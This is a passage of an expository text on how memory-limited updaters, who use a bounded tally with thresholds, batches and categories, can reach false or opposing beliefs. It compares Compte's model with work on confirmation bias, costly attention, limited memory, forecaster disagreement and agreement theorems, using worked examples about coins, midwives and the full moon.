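The threshold, the batch size and the choice of categories can each lead one person to a false belief. They can also make two people disagree even if both watch the same signals, compare the same hypotheses and never mistake which hypothesis a signal supports. Some other differences between two such people fade after a few observations.

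### Different pasts, priors and memories

Suppose two people use Compte's tally with the same threshold, but earlier experience has left one at −2 and the other at 2. Each counted signal pushes both tallies the same way, so the gap between them never grows. It shrinks whenever one tally is stuck at its limit while the other can still move. Once the tallies meet, they stay equal. With K = 2 and 70% of moves upward, they take about eight counted signals to meet, on average. A midwife's years on a different ward therefore can't explain a long disagreement with her new colleagues, provided she updates as they do.

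A small difference in memory doesn't put people on opposite sides either. If one person has K = 2 and the other K = 3, their tallies end up at most one step apart, so they never lean opposite ways.

Different priors do keep people apart. With K = 2 and d = 3, the tally can multiply the prior odds by at most d^K, which is 9. Someone who starts below 10% can never come to think the hypothesis more likely than not. Suppose one person starts at 90% and the other at 10%, and their tallies move together:

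| Shared tally | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of the person who started at 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Belief of the person who started at 10% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The two people's probabilities always differ by at least 49 percentage points, and they never favor the same hypothesis. The first person's odds are always 81 times the second's. Two Bayesians with these priors would keep the same ratio, but their odds can grow without limit, so enough evidence would make both almost certain of the same hypothesis.

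People can also differ in d, the power they give the tally. Compte argues that people have reason to use a lower d when one kind of mistake would be much worse for them than the other. If two people have even priors and a tally of 2, the one using d = 3 would hold a belief of 90% and the one using d = 1.5 a belief of 69%, so both would favour the same hypothesis but with different confidence.

### Different thresholds and categories

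Two people with the same prior can settle on opposite sides only if they count different signals or group them differently. At least one of them must also face an irregular problem, or they will disagree only occasionally. If 70% of each person's moves favour the truth, each leans the wrong way less than 7% of the time, so they lean opposite ways at most 13% of the time. More memory would reduce that figure.

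A slight difference in threshold is enough to make one problem irregular. An example is the coin that lands tails 70% of the time, when people compare that rate with a rival rate of 80%. A person with β = 0.1 counts every toss and leans towards 80% about 83% of the time. A person with β = 0.2 counts only heads, so her tally soon reaches the limit on the 70% side and stays there. If the true rate were 80%, her tally would end up in the same place, and the two would lean opposite ways even more often, about 94% of the time.

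Different categories can make the disagreement permanent. Suppose the two midwives who have worked on the same ward for twenty years each have β = 0.4 and compare no lunar effect with a 20% rise in births at full moon. The first notices when the ward is overstretched, so she treats every day with up to twelve births as quiet. She counts only busy full-moon days, which all favour the effect. The second notices when the ward is unusually calm, and calls a day quiet only if it has eight births or fewer. She counts only quiet full-moon days, which all count against the effect.

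If the moon has no effect, the first midwife reaches the top of her tally after about three months on average, and the second reaches the bottom of hers after about two. With even priors, each is then 90% sure the other is wrong. Neither has misread any day, and their remaining years on the ward will hardly change their beliefs. The second midwife is right, but she would have reached the same belief if the effect were real. Dorst's fans and critics have perfect memories, but they also disagree because they notice different things.

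### Different schedules

People who use the same categories and threshold can still disagree if they update at different intervals. Suppose two people watch the 70% coin, compare it with the 80% alternative and use no threshold. One updates after every toss and leans towards 80% about 83% of the time. The other updates after every ten tosses and leans towards 70% about 68% of the time. These shares total 151%, so they must lean opposite ways at least half the time, however closely their tallies are correlated.

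Better memory makes the two people disagree more often. With K = 3, the shares rise to 92% and 79%, so they lean opposite ways at least 71% of the time. If K could grow without limit, they would disagree almost always. This happens because more memory helps each of them follow a different trend more reliably. If bad luck had caused the disagreement, more memory would bring them together.

If the coin's true rate were 80%, they would agree at least 73% of the time, because the first would lean towards 80% about 94% of the time and the second about 79%. Whether a schedule misleads someone can therefore depend on the coin's true rate.

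Even people who update equally often can disagree if their batches start at different points. In the three-cell example, a person can hold only the beliefs 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Each signal is correct 60% of the time, and the first matching pair fixes her belief permanently. Suppose two people both see the sequence + − − + + +, where + favours the hypothesis.

- The first person groups it as (+ −), (− +), (+ +). The two mixed pairs leave her at 1/2, and the last pair takes her to 5/6.
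- The second person considers the first signal alone, which is too weak to move her, and then works in pairs. Her first pair is (− −), which takes her to 1/6. The next pair, (+ +), would bring a Bayesian from 1/6 to only 31%, which is still in the lowest cell.

They have seen the same six signals, and no later evidence will change either belief. If the hypothesis is true, two people who are one signal out of step in this way have a 22% chance of settling permanently on opposite beliefs, a 58% chance of both being right and a 20% chance of both being wrong. Two people who saw entirely separate signals would settle on opposite beliefs 43% of the time, so sharing the evidence only cuts the risk by about half.

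This split is permanent only if the cells are too wide for a pair of signals to cross. In Compte's tally, which can always move back, people who are one signal apart disagree from time to time but have the same long-run tendency.

### Misreading contrary evidence

Confirmation bias is the most familiar explanation. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model a person who initially considers two hypotheses equally likely and receives signals that are each correct with probability θ. Whenever she leans towards one hypothesis, she misreads a contrary signal as supporting it with probability q. She never misreads a supporting signal, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to what she thinks she saw.

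Once she believes the false hypothesis, she perceives support for it with probability (1 − θ) + qθ. When q is above 1 − 1/(2θ), this probability is above one half, so her belief tends to grow stronger and she may never recover. With θ = 0.75, the threshold for q is 1/3, and if q = 1/2, she becomes certain of the false hypothesis about 13% of the time and certain of the truth the rest of the time. Weaker signals make this error more likely. With θ = 0.6 and the same q, she becomes certain of the false hypothesis 34% of the time.

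Rabin and Schrag describe one psychological experiment that supports this bias, by John Darley and Paget Gross. Seventy students judged the abilities of a nine-year-old girl. Those who saw her in a well-off suburb estimated her reading level at 4.29 school grades on average, and those who saw her in a poor part of a city estimated it at 3.90. Other students saw one of these backgrounds and also watched a film of her answering test questions with mixed success. The film was the same for both groups, but their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71. The experimenters assigned the backgrounds, so the students had no earlier difference of opinion that could explain the result. A fixed threshold can't easily explain it either, since both groups watched the same answers and judged the same question.

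The two theories make different predictions about who will disagree. In Compte's model, the structure of the question determines the direction of people's errors, so people with the same threshold, schedule and categories make the same mistake. In Rabin and Schrag's model, beliefs depend on the first few signals and on chance misreadings, so even people with identical habits can reach opposite conclusions. Compte considers the two explanations compatible. Because the striking evidence about the moon all favors the believers, confirmation bias should be easier to sustain among them than among doubters.

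### Paying for a closer look

People can also disagree because reading evidence closely takes effort. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives an example in which two Bayesians guess whether A or B is true and win 1 if they are right. One gives A a 70% chance and the other gives it 30%. A public signal has two parts. The first is 60% accurate and free to read, and the second is 80% accurate but reading it reduces the payoff by 0.1.

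Suppose the free part favours A. The first person's belief in A rises to 78%. Reading the second part would raise her chance of guessing correctly only to 80%, so it is worth 0.02 to her and she doesn't pay. The second person's belief in A rises to 39%, which leaves her unsure. Reading the second part would raise her chance of guessing correctly from 61% to 80%, so she pays. It favours B, and her belief in A falls to 14%. The gap between the two people has grown from 40 percentage points to 64. If the first person had also read the second part, her belief in A would have fallen to 47%, and the gap would have narrowed to 33 points.

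An observer who saw the whole signal would think the first person had confirmation bias. But people in this model study contrary evidence more carefully than supporting evidence, while those in Rabin and Schrag's model misread contrary evidence. The disagreement would also fade if similar signals kept arriving, because both people would eventually learn the truth from the free parts alone.

Nimark and Sundaresan, in *Inattention and belief polarization*, explain why disagreement might not fade. In their model, Bayesians choose what kind of signal to receive, and they choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe. The surer they are, the less informative the signals they choose, and once they are sure enough, they choose signals that carry no information and stop learning. According to Vaccari, people who start out identical can end up in opposing groups this way.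 Although such people have access to the same evidence, they don't all see the same evidence.

### Too many hypotheses to keep in mind

The explanations so far involve only two hypotheses. Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, studies people who have M memory states for comparing N hypotheses and use the best rule their memory allows. When M is large compared with N, they almost always choose as a Bayesian would, so they agree. When memory is scarce, the best rule may ignore some hypotheses.

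In one of Leung's examples, there are three equally likely hypotheses, three memory states and three kinds of signal. Each kind of signal favours one hypothesis and is *I* times as probable if that hypothesis is true as it is otherwise. Someone who gives each hypothesis one memory state, and always believes the latest signal, is right with probability

*I* ÷ (*I* + 2)

Someone who ignores one hypothesis, and uses all three states to compare the other two, can get as close as she likes to

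2/3 × *I*² ÷ (1 + *I*²)

With *I* = 2, these come to 50% and 53%, so she does better by ignoring a hypothesis that is as likely as the others. The advantage lasts until *I* reaches 3. Because the hypotheses are symmetric, she has no reason to drop one rather than another, and two equally capable people may drop different ones. With four hypotheses, if one person considers only the first two and the other only the last two, they can never agree.

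Leung also shows that a difference in memory alone can cause complete disagreement. Suppose two people both assign three hypotheses priors of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the signals distinguish the second from the third almost perfectly but hardly distinguish either from the first. A person with one memory state can't learn anything, so she always chooses the first hypothesis. A person with two states does best to ignore the first hypothesis and decide between the others, and is right nearly 60% of the time. The two therefore never give the same answer, even though they see the same evidence. This can't happen with two hypotheses if both people have enough memory to benefit from learning, so it doesn't explain a dispute over whether the moon affects births. It may matter more in disputes with many possible explanations.

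The philosopher Daniel Singer and his colleagues also traced polarization to limited memory in *Rational Social and Political Polarization* (2019). In their simulations, people exchange reasons but can remember only some of them. Groups whose members forget the reasons that fit worst with their overall view tend to split into opposing camps. Compte's updater, by contrast, discards weak evidence whether or not it fits her view.

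### If only the schedule or the categories differ

These theories could all describe the same quarrel. They differ more clearly over what would happen to two people who were alike in every way except their schedule or their categories. Only Compte discusses both changes, but the other models have implications for them:

| Model | Only the schedule differs | Only the categories differ |
|---|---|---|
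| Compte | They can lean opposite ways most of the time | They can become fixed on opposite hypotheses |
| Rabin and Schrag | The one who waits longer before forming a view is less likely to go wrong | No effect, unless one set of categories makes signals easier to misread |
| Vaccari | No effect, unless it changes the cost or benefit of reading closely | The same |
| Nimark and Sundaresan | No effect, if both choose the same signals | They choose what to observe, so different categories would usually result from different beliefs |
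| Leung | Each adapts her rule to her schedule, and they agree if memory is ample | One may drop a hypothesis that her categories make hard to distinguish |

The entry for the schedule in Rabin and Schrag's model follows from their assumption that a person reads signals correctly while she has no opinion. Suppose θ = 0.75 and q = 1/2, and she looks at eleven signals before forming a view, then continues one at a time. Waiting lowers her chance of becoming certain of the false hypothesis from 13% to about 2%, so it helps in their model as well as in Compte's. An experiment could still distinguish the models by randomly assigning people to different schedules. On a question like the one about the coin, Compte's model predicts that the groups will differ from each other, while Rabin and Schrag's predicts disagreement within each group.

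### Forecasters who can see each other's forecasts

Professional forecasters provide some evidence from outside the laboratory, because surveys record when they revise their forecasts. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018), in *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, followed about 75 forecasters who predicted annual US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014. They could change their forecasts on Bloomberg's terminals at any time, starting up to 18 months before the end of the year they were predicting. On average, only 40–50% did so in a given month. At least that many were paying attention, since others may have looked at the news and left their forecasts unchanged. Those who updated were more accurate than those who didn't.

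Giacomini and colleagues found that forecasters who updated at the same time still disagreed. The disagreement persisted even near the end of the year, when official figures had already revealed most of that year's inflation. Some economists explain disagreement among forecasters by the age of their information, but then people who update at the same time should agree. Old information probably couldn't have explained all of the disagreement, because if every forecaster had a 45% chance of updating each month, only about 17% would have gone three months without updating.

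Disagreement here means the standard deviation of the inflation forecasts. Its course over time could be reproduced only if forecasters started from different models of inflation and updated infrequently. Versions in which everyone paid full attention, or everyone used the same model, produced too little disagreement. In the preferred version, forecasters who update follow Bayes' rule and all give public news the same weight. This version fits well except in the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

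These findings resemble the case of different priors more than that of different schedules. They don't test whether schedules alone can push people towards opposite conclusions, because forecasters learn the true figure every year and then start on a new one, whereas a midwife never receives an official figure for the effect of the moon. Forecasters may also have reasons to publish something other than their real opinion, such as concern for their careers, and the term "models" here includes any such adjustment.

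### Would exchanging opinions help?

The Bloomberg terminal shows every forecast beside the name of the institution that made it, along with the current average. Forecasters could easily have copied one another, but Giacomini and colleagues found no sign that they did. This is surprising in light of a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. He proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule on different private information, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for that event. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

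John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if two people take turns announcing their probabilities and each learns from what the other says, they will agree after a finite number of rounds, provided each has only finitely many possible pieces of information.

For example, someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and Anna and Ben want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Anna learns only whether it is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Suppose the number is 1.

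1. Anna says 1/3. She would say the same for any number from 1 to 6, so Ben learns nothing new.
2. Ben says 1/2. Anna learns nothing new either, because she already knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3.
3. Anna says 1/3 again. If the number had been 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities. Ben's answer would have ruled out 5 and 6, since he would have said zero for either, and she would now be certain of 4. Ben can therefore rule out 4.
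4. Ben moves to 1/3, and they agree.

Anna's second answer changes Ben's mind even though it repeats her first. To learn from it, he has to work out what she would have said in every other case. He also has to share her prior, so the theorem doesn't apply to people who start at 90% and 10%. It also doesn't cover Bayesians who disagree about how their signals arise.

The two people watching the coin have no private evidence to exchange, since both saw every toss, but they could learn from each other that their rules give different results. If the true rate is 70%, then at least half the time the one who updates on every toss leans towards 80% while the other leans towards 70%. If the true rate is 80%, this combination occurs less than 9% of the time. An observer who knew both rules could therefore treat this disagreement as evidence for 70%, because it is at least 5.9 times as likely at that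 rate as at 80%. Starting from even odds, she would be at least 85% sure that the rate is 70%.

The people themselves would need the same knowledge to benefit, and Compte's updater doesn't have it. Suppose that after every ten tosses each of them counts the other's current leaning as one more signal. About 70% of the moves of the person who updates on every toss would still be towards 80%, and about 65% of her colleague's moves would now be towards 80% too. They would usually agree, but on the wrong rate. The person with the more misleading schedule would draw the other to her view because her opinion is more one-sided.

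Knowing how someone forms opinions matters in Rabin and Schrag's model too. A Bayesian who hears only which hypothesis a biased person favours should move towards it, because biased people are still right more often than wrong. But suppose θ = 0.75 and q = 0.95, and the person reports having seen four signals for A and three for B. The person thinks the odds on A are 3 to 1. The B signals can't have been misread to suit that view, but most of the A signals may have been. The correct odds on A are therefore only 0.63 to 1, and the Bayesian should conclude that B is more likely.

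In Leung's model, seeing each other's choices doesn't guarantee that people will agree. A choice is another signal, and a person with too little memory can't use it. For example, someone with a single memory state can't respond to other people's choices at all.

Most real people seem to keep their beliefs when they learn that others disagree. *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025) reports a study of 1,250 Americans' views on 96 issues in science, politics, morality and religion. Most kept their views even after learning that they had greatly underestimated how many people disagreed with them. The paper describes four reasons why people may do this: they think those who disagree are ignorant, biased or unintelligent; they think the question has no knowable answer; they expect changing their minds to have bad social or personal consequences; or they don't put in the mental effort that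 updating requires.

Only the last of these resembles the limits in Compte's model. A midwife who dismisses her colleague as biased has a different problem, and changing how either of them records births might not be enough to solve it.

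## What an updater can do to correct the error

Larger batches and finer categories correct a false belief by changing how the tally moves. An updater who keeps the same signals and tally can instead change how she interprets each tally value.

### Allowing for the drift

Take again the coin that lands tails either 70% or 80% of the time, with K = 2 and every toss counted. Let hypothesis 1 be 70%, so that heads move the tally up and tails move it down. The tally is then usually negative whichever rate is true. A Bayesian who could see only the tally would ask how much more often its current value occurs under one hypothesis than under the other. The long-run share of time at s is proportional to r^s, so dividing the share under hypothesis 1 by the share under hypothesis 2 gives

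odds on hypothesis 1 = prior odds × Λ × D^s

As before, D is the value of r under hypothesis 1 divided by its value under hypothesis 2. The correction factor, Λ, is the ratio earlier called Z, which is the share of time the tally spends at zero under hypothesis 1 divided by that share under hypothesis 2. Compte proves that if the updater's prior is accurate, no other way of turning the tally into a belief leads to better decisions on average (Proposition 1).

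For the coin, r is 3/7 at a rate of 70% and 1/4 at a rate of 80%, so each step contributes a factor of 1.71. The tally is at zero 10.65% of the time at the 70% rate and 4.69% of the time at the 80% rate, so Λ, the ratio of the two, is 2.27.

| Tally | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time if the rate is 70% | 58% | 25% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Share of time if the rate is 80% | 75% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
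| Corrected odds on 70% | 0.77 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 3.89 | 6.67 |
| Uncorrected odds on 70%, d = 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The uncorrected updater takes a tally of −1 as evidence for 80% by 3 to 1, when it is evidence for 70% by 1.32 to 1. Only the lowest tally favours 80%, and only slightly. She has to correct both Λ and d, because if she used the right Λ but kept d = 3, she would still take a tally of −1 as evidence for 80%.

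The correction makes her beliefs much more reasonable but her guesses only a little better, because changing how she reads the tally can't recover information the tally didn't store. If the two rates are equally likely, she names the right one 54% of the time without the correction and 58.5% with it. More memory couldn't raise the second figure above 59%, because the tally stays near the bottom at either rate. Hellman and Cover's formula implies that the best rule with five memory states would be right 75% of the time.

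### Cruder remedies

To calculate Λ, she must know how the tally behaves under each hypothesis. Compte also considers what she could do without this knowledge, if she has to use the same rule for every question.

She could trust the tally less when one mistake would lose her a larger payoff than the other. Suppose she earns 2 for acting on 70% when it is true, 1 for acting on 80% when it is true, and nothing for a mistake. If the rates are equally likely and she relies on her prior, she always acts on 70% and earns 1.00 on average. The table also shows what she would earn in a regular problem with the same payoffs, where 70% of moves favour the truth whichever hypothesis is true.

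| Her rule | Regular problem | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| K = 2, d = 3 | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| K = 2, d = 1.5 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| K = 1, d = 3 | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| K = 3, d = 3 | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| K = 2, d = 3, after a single signal | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| K = 2, with Λ and D correct | 1.35 | 1.00 |

With d = 1.5, she acts on 80% only when the tally reaches its limit. She loses less on the coin but also gains less in the regular problem, so the lower power is better if more than about a third of her problems resemble the coin. If the stakes were equal, an uncorrected tally would not harm her decisions even here, since she would be right 54% of the time instead of 50%. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on the stakes, whereas a Bayesian forms the same belief regardless of them.

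Compte and Postlewaite (2012), in *Cautiousness*, find a similar reason for caution in estimating quantities. In one example, a person can report her estimate unchanged or subtract a fixed amount first. Her loss is the square of her error, plus an extra penalty for each unit by which she overshoots. Subtracting is better only if the penalty per unit is more than twice the amount subtracted and her estimates are noisy enough. She needs to know only which rule works better, not how her errors are distributed.

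She could also keep fewer mental states. Going from K = 1 to K = 3 raises her earnings in the regular problem from 1.20 to 1.43, but lowers them on the coin from 0.76 to 0.57. With more states, the tally follows its drift more reliably, and she holds a more extreme belief when it reaches the end. Compte concludes that people may have reason to keep few states even if memory takes no effort. She could instead add states and reduce d. Going from five states to seven while lowering d from 3 to 2.08 keeps her most extreme belief at 90%, but she loses part of what the extra states would gain her in regular problems.

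More signals have a similar effect. If the true rate is 70%, the probability that she leans towards 80% is 70% after one toss, 78% after three and 83% in the long run. As the tosses accumulate, her average earnings fall from 0.70 to 0.64, whereas a Bayesian would never expect free evidence to lower her earnings. In the regular problem, her average earnings rise from 1.05 to 1.35.

Lowering the threshold can weaken a drift, but it can also make the updater lean the right way less often. Suppose that 80% of counted signals favour hypothesis 1 when it is true and 70% still favour it when it is false. A lower threshold adds weak signals, split evenly between the two hypotheses, which make up a fifth of the new total. The shares fall to 74% and 66%. When hypothesis 1 is false, the updater leans the wrong way 76% of the time instead of 83%. In the regular problem, the same change reduces the time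 she leans the right way from 83% to 76%.

Evenly split signals can never reverse a drift. A larger cut in the threshold may let in signals that are not evenly split and reverse the error rather than remove it, as it does with the full moon. Compte finds a few very lopsided problems in which counting weak evidence helps someone who already corrects for the drift (Proposition 4). In these problems, the tally would otherwise stay at its limit under both hypotheses, and the added noise moves it away.

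### Why she doesn't notice the fault

An updater may never learn that her tally is lopsided, and so may never look for a remedy. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, argue that people use their beliefs about the world to decide which data deserve attention. If those beliefs are wrong, people may ignore the data that would reveal the error.

Their main example is a patient who takes a cold medicine. Suppose she recovers quickly from half her colds, whether or not she takes it. She is certain that she would recover quickly from only 20% of them without it, but she isn't sure how well it works. She therefore tracks the colds she treats, finds that she recovers quickly from half, and credits the medicine with the extra 30 percentage points. She doesn't track the untreated colds because she thinks she already knows how often she recovers quickly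 from those.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error like this attentionally stable, meaning that the data a person notices never become overwhelmingly more probable under the truth than under her own view. They show that such an error can persist no matter how much it harms her, because she uses her mistaken view to judge the value of the data she neglects (Proposition 5). They also cite experiments in which very high stakes hardly reduced several common biases.

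Better records alone don't help either, because someone who can consult a full record of the past will still look up only what she considers useful (Proposition 6). The paper gives the example of a bagel seller who chose sensible quantities but kept charging the wrong prices. The economist Levitt discovered the pricing error using the seller's own data.

The same reasoning applies to Compte's updater, who treats her tally as if it were balanced, with Λ equal to 1. If she is certain of this, she has no reason to check how the tally would move under each hypothesis. A tally that stays near the 80% end is also what she would expect if the rate were 80%. The patient would discover her mistake if she paid attention to everything, but Compte's updater is worse off in this respect because she may lack the memory to do so.

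People are more likely to discover an error when they are unsure of something related to it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and others in which people made repeated predictions and could see the results. Those who had to learn the relevant probabilities from experience were more likely to correct their base-rate neglect than those who were given the probabilities at the start.

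This also explains how an outsider can help even if she knows less and shares the insider's mistake. A newcomer to the ward has a reason to keep track of ordinary nights, because she doesn't know how busy they are, and she may then notice that full-moon nights are no busier. An experienced midwife already knows what an ordinary night is like, so she has no reason to keep track.

The theory also predicts that overly coarse categories will last longer than overly fine ones, because someone who makes a needless distinction collects the data that show it makes no difference, while someone who pools two kinds of day lacks the data that would show they differ. But the theory may overstate how easily people discover errors, because it assumes that they think of the correct explanation once the data they notice strongly favour it.

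### When every hypothesis is wrong

If the truth isn't among a person's hypotheses, updating cautiously may bring her nearer to it, though closer attention won't lead her there. Bervoets and colleagues' cautious updater moves only part of the way to the Bayesian belief and eventually predicts as well as the best mixture of her hypotheses. The fraction she moves must shrink over time, but not so fast that she effectively stops learning.

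In one example, a person thinks that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. Each of her hypotheses treats diet and sleep as unrelated, but a mixture of the hypotheses can reproduce the connection. The cautious updater therefore learns to predict diet, sleep and health correctly, while a Bayesian with the same hypotheses does not.

A cautious updater can predict better than a Bayesian, but she gets closer to the truth about whether A or B holds only when the Bayesian would have been wrong. Suppose A is true and a signal occurs two-thirds of the time, but a person wrongly thinks that it occurs 10% of the time under A and 90% under B. A Bayesian with this view becomes certain of B, while the cautious updater ends up giving A a probability of 7/24, or 29%. If the person instead thinks that the signal occurs 90% of the time under A and 10% under B, the Bayesian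 becomes certain of A, and the cautious updater stops at 17/24, or 71%.

In both cases, her failure to become certain is a useful sign that her model may be wrong. If one of her hypotheses were right and she could tell them apart, she would eventually become sure of it. Bervoets and colleagues suggest using this as a test, though they leave open how long to wait before concluding that the model is wrong.

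This kind of caution doesn't solve the tally problem, because it requires an exact belief and a count of observations, which five memory states can't hold. She must also be equally cautious about every signal. Suppose the coin's true rate is 80% and she compares it with 70%. Bervoets and colleagues' result for unequal caution implies that she ends up evenly divided between the two rates if she responds to tails only three-quarters as strongly as to heads, and that she becomes certain of 70% if she responds less than 58% as strongly. A threshold that removes tails altogether is the extreme case of unequal caution.

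### Could she work out the drift for herself?

Compte's updater seems to know too much to make this mistake. To find that a tail favours 80% with a strength of 1.14, she has to divide 0.8 by 0.7, and she could use the same two numbers to calculate Λ. For the coin, she could calculate Λ from the strengths alone, because if a tail favours one hypothesis by 8/7 and a head favours the other by 3/2, the rates must be 80% and 70%.

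This objection is weaker when there are more than two possible outcomes. A strength is a ratio of two probabilities, so it doesn't show how common a signal is. A strength of 3 could come from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 or of 0.006 and 0.002. With two outcomes, the ratios determine the probabilities, but with four, as with the rare pair, they generally don't. A midwife may correctly judge that a busy full-moon night is fairly strong evidence without knowing how often such nights would occur under either theory.

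Compte replies that understanding what one signal indicates is much easier than understanding the process that produces the whole series. A Bayesian who didn't know the process would have to learn about it and answer the original question at the same time, which Compte thinks is too demanding. Compte and Postlewaite add that giving her a prior over possible processes wouldn't solve the problem, because she would then need to know the numbers that describe that prior. They prefer to assume that people compare a few simple rules and learn which works best.

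This separates Compte's approach from most work on people with wrong models. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews that work, in which people update and make decisions within an incorrect model of their environment. Compte's updater reads each signal correctly, and her d comes from what works on average across problems. Compte accepts that she behaves as if she wrongly believed her tally to be balanced, so it can be hard to tell from a person's beliefs alone which approach describes them.

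Judging the strength of signals might not correct her error either. Compte suggests letting strong signals move the tally two steps. If every head moved it two steps, ten typical tosses of the 70% coin, with seven tails and three heads, would still produce seven steps towards 80% and only six towards 70%. Three steps for a head would be enough, but she would need to judge strength accurately. Compte warns that noisy judgements would add random moves and could make her decisions worse than the simple tally does.

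His reply is more convincing about the exact value of Λ than about a rough correction. With d = 3 and equal stakes, any correction factor between 3 and 9 would make her favour the same hypothesis as a fully corrected updater at every tally. She would need to know only that the tally drifts strongly towards 80% at either rate. She can't learn this by watching one coin, because that shows her how the tally moves only at the coin's true rate. She would have to work out the drift at the other rate from the hypothesis itself, or have seen other coins whose rates she later learned.
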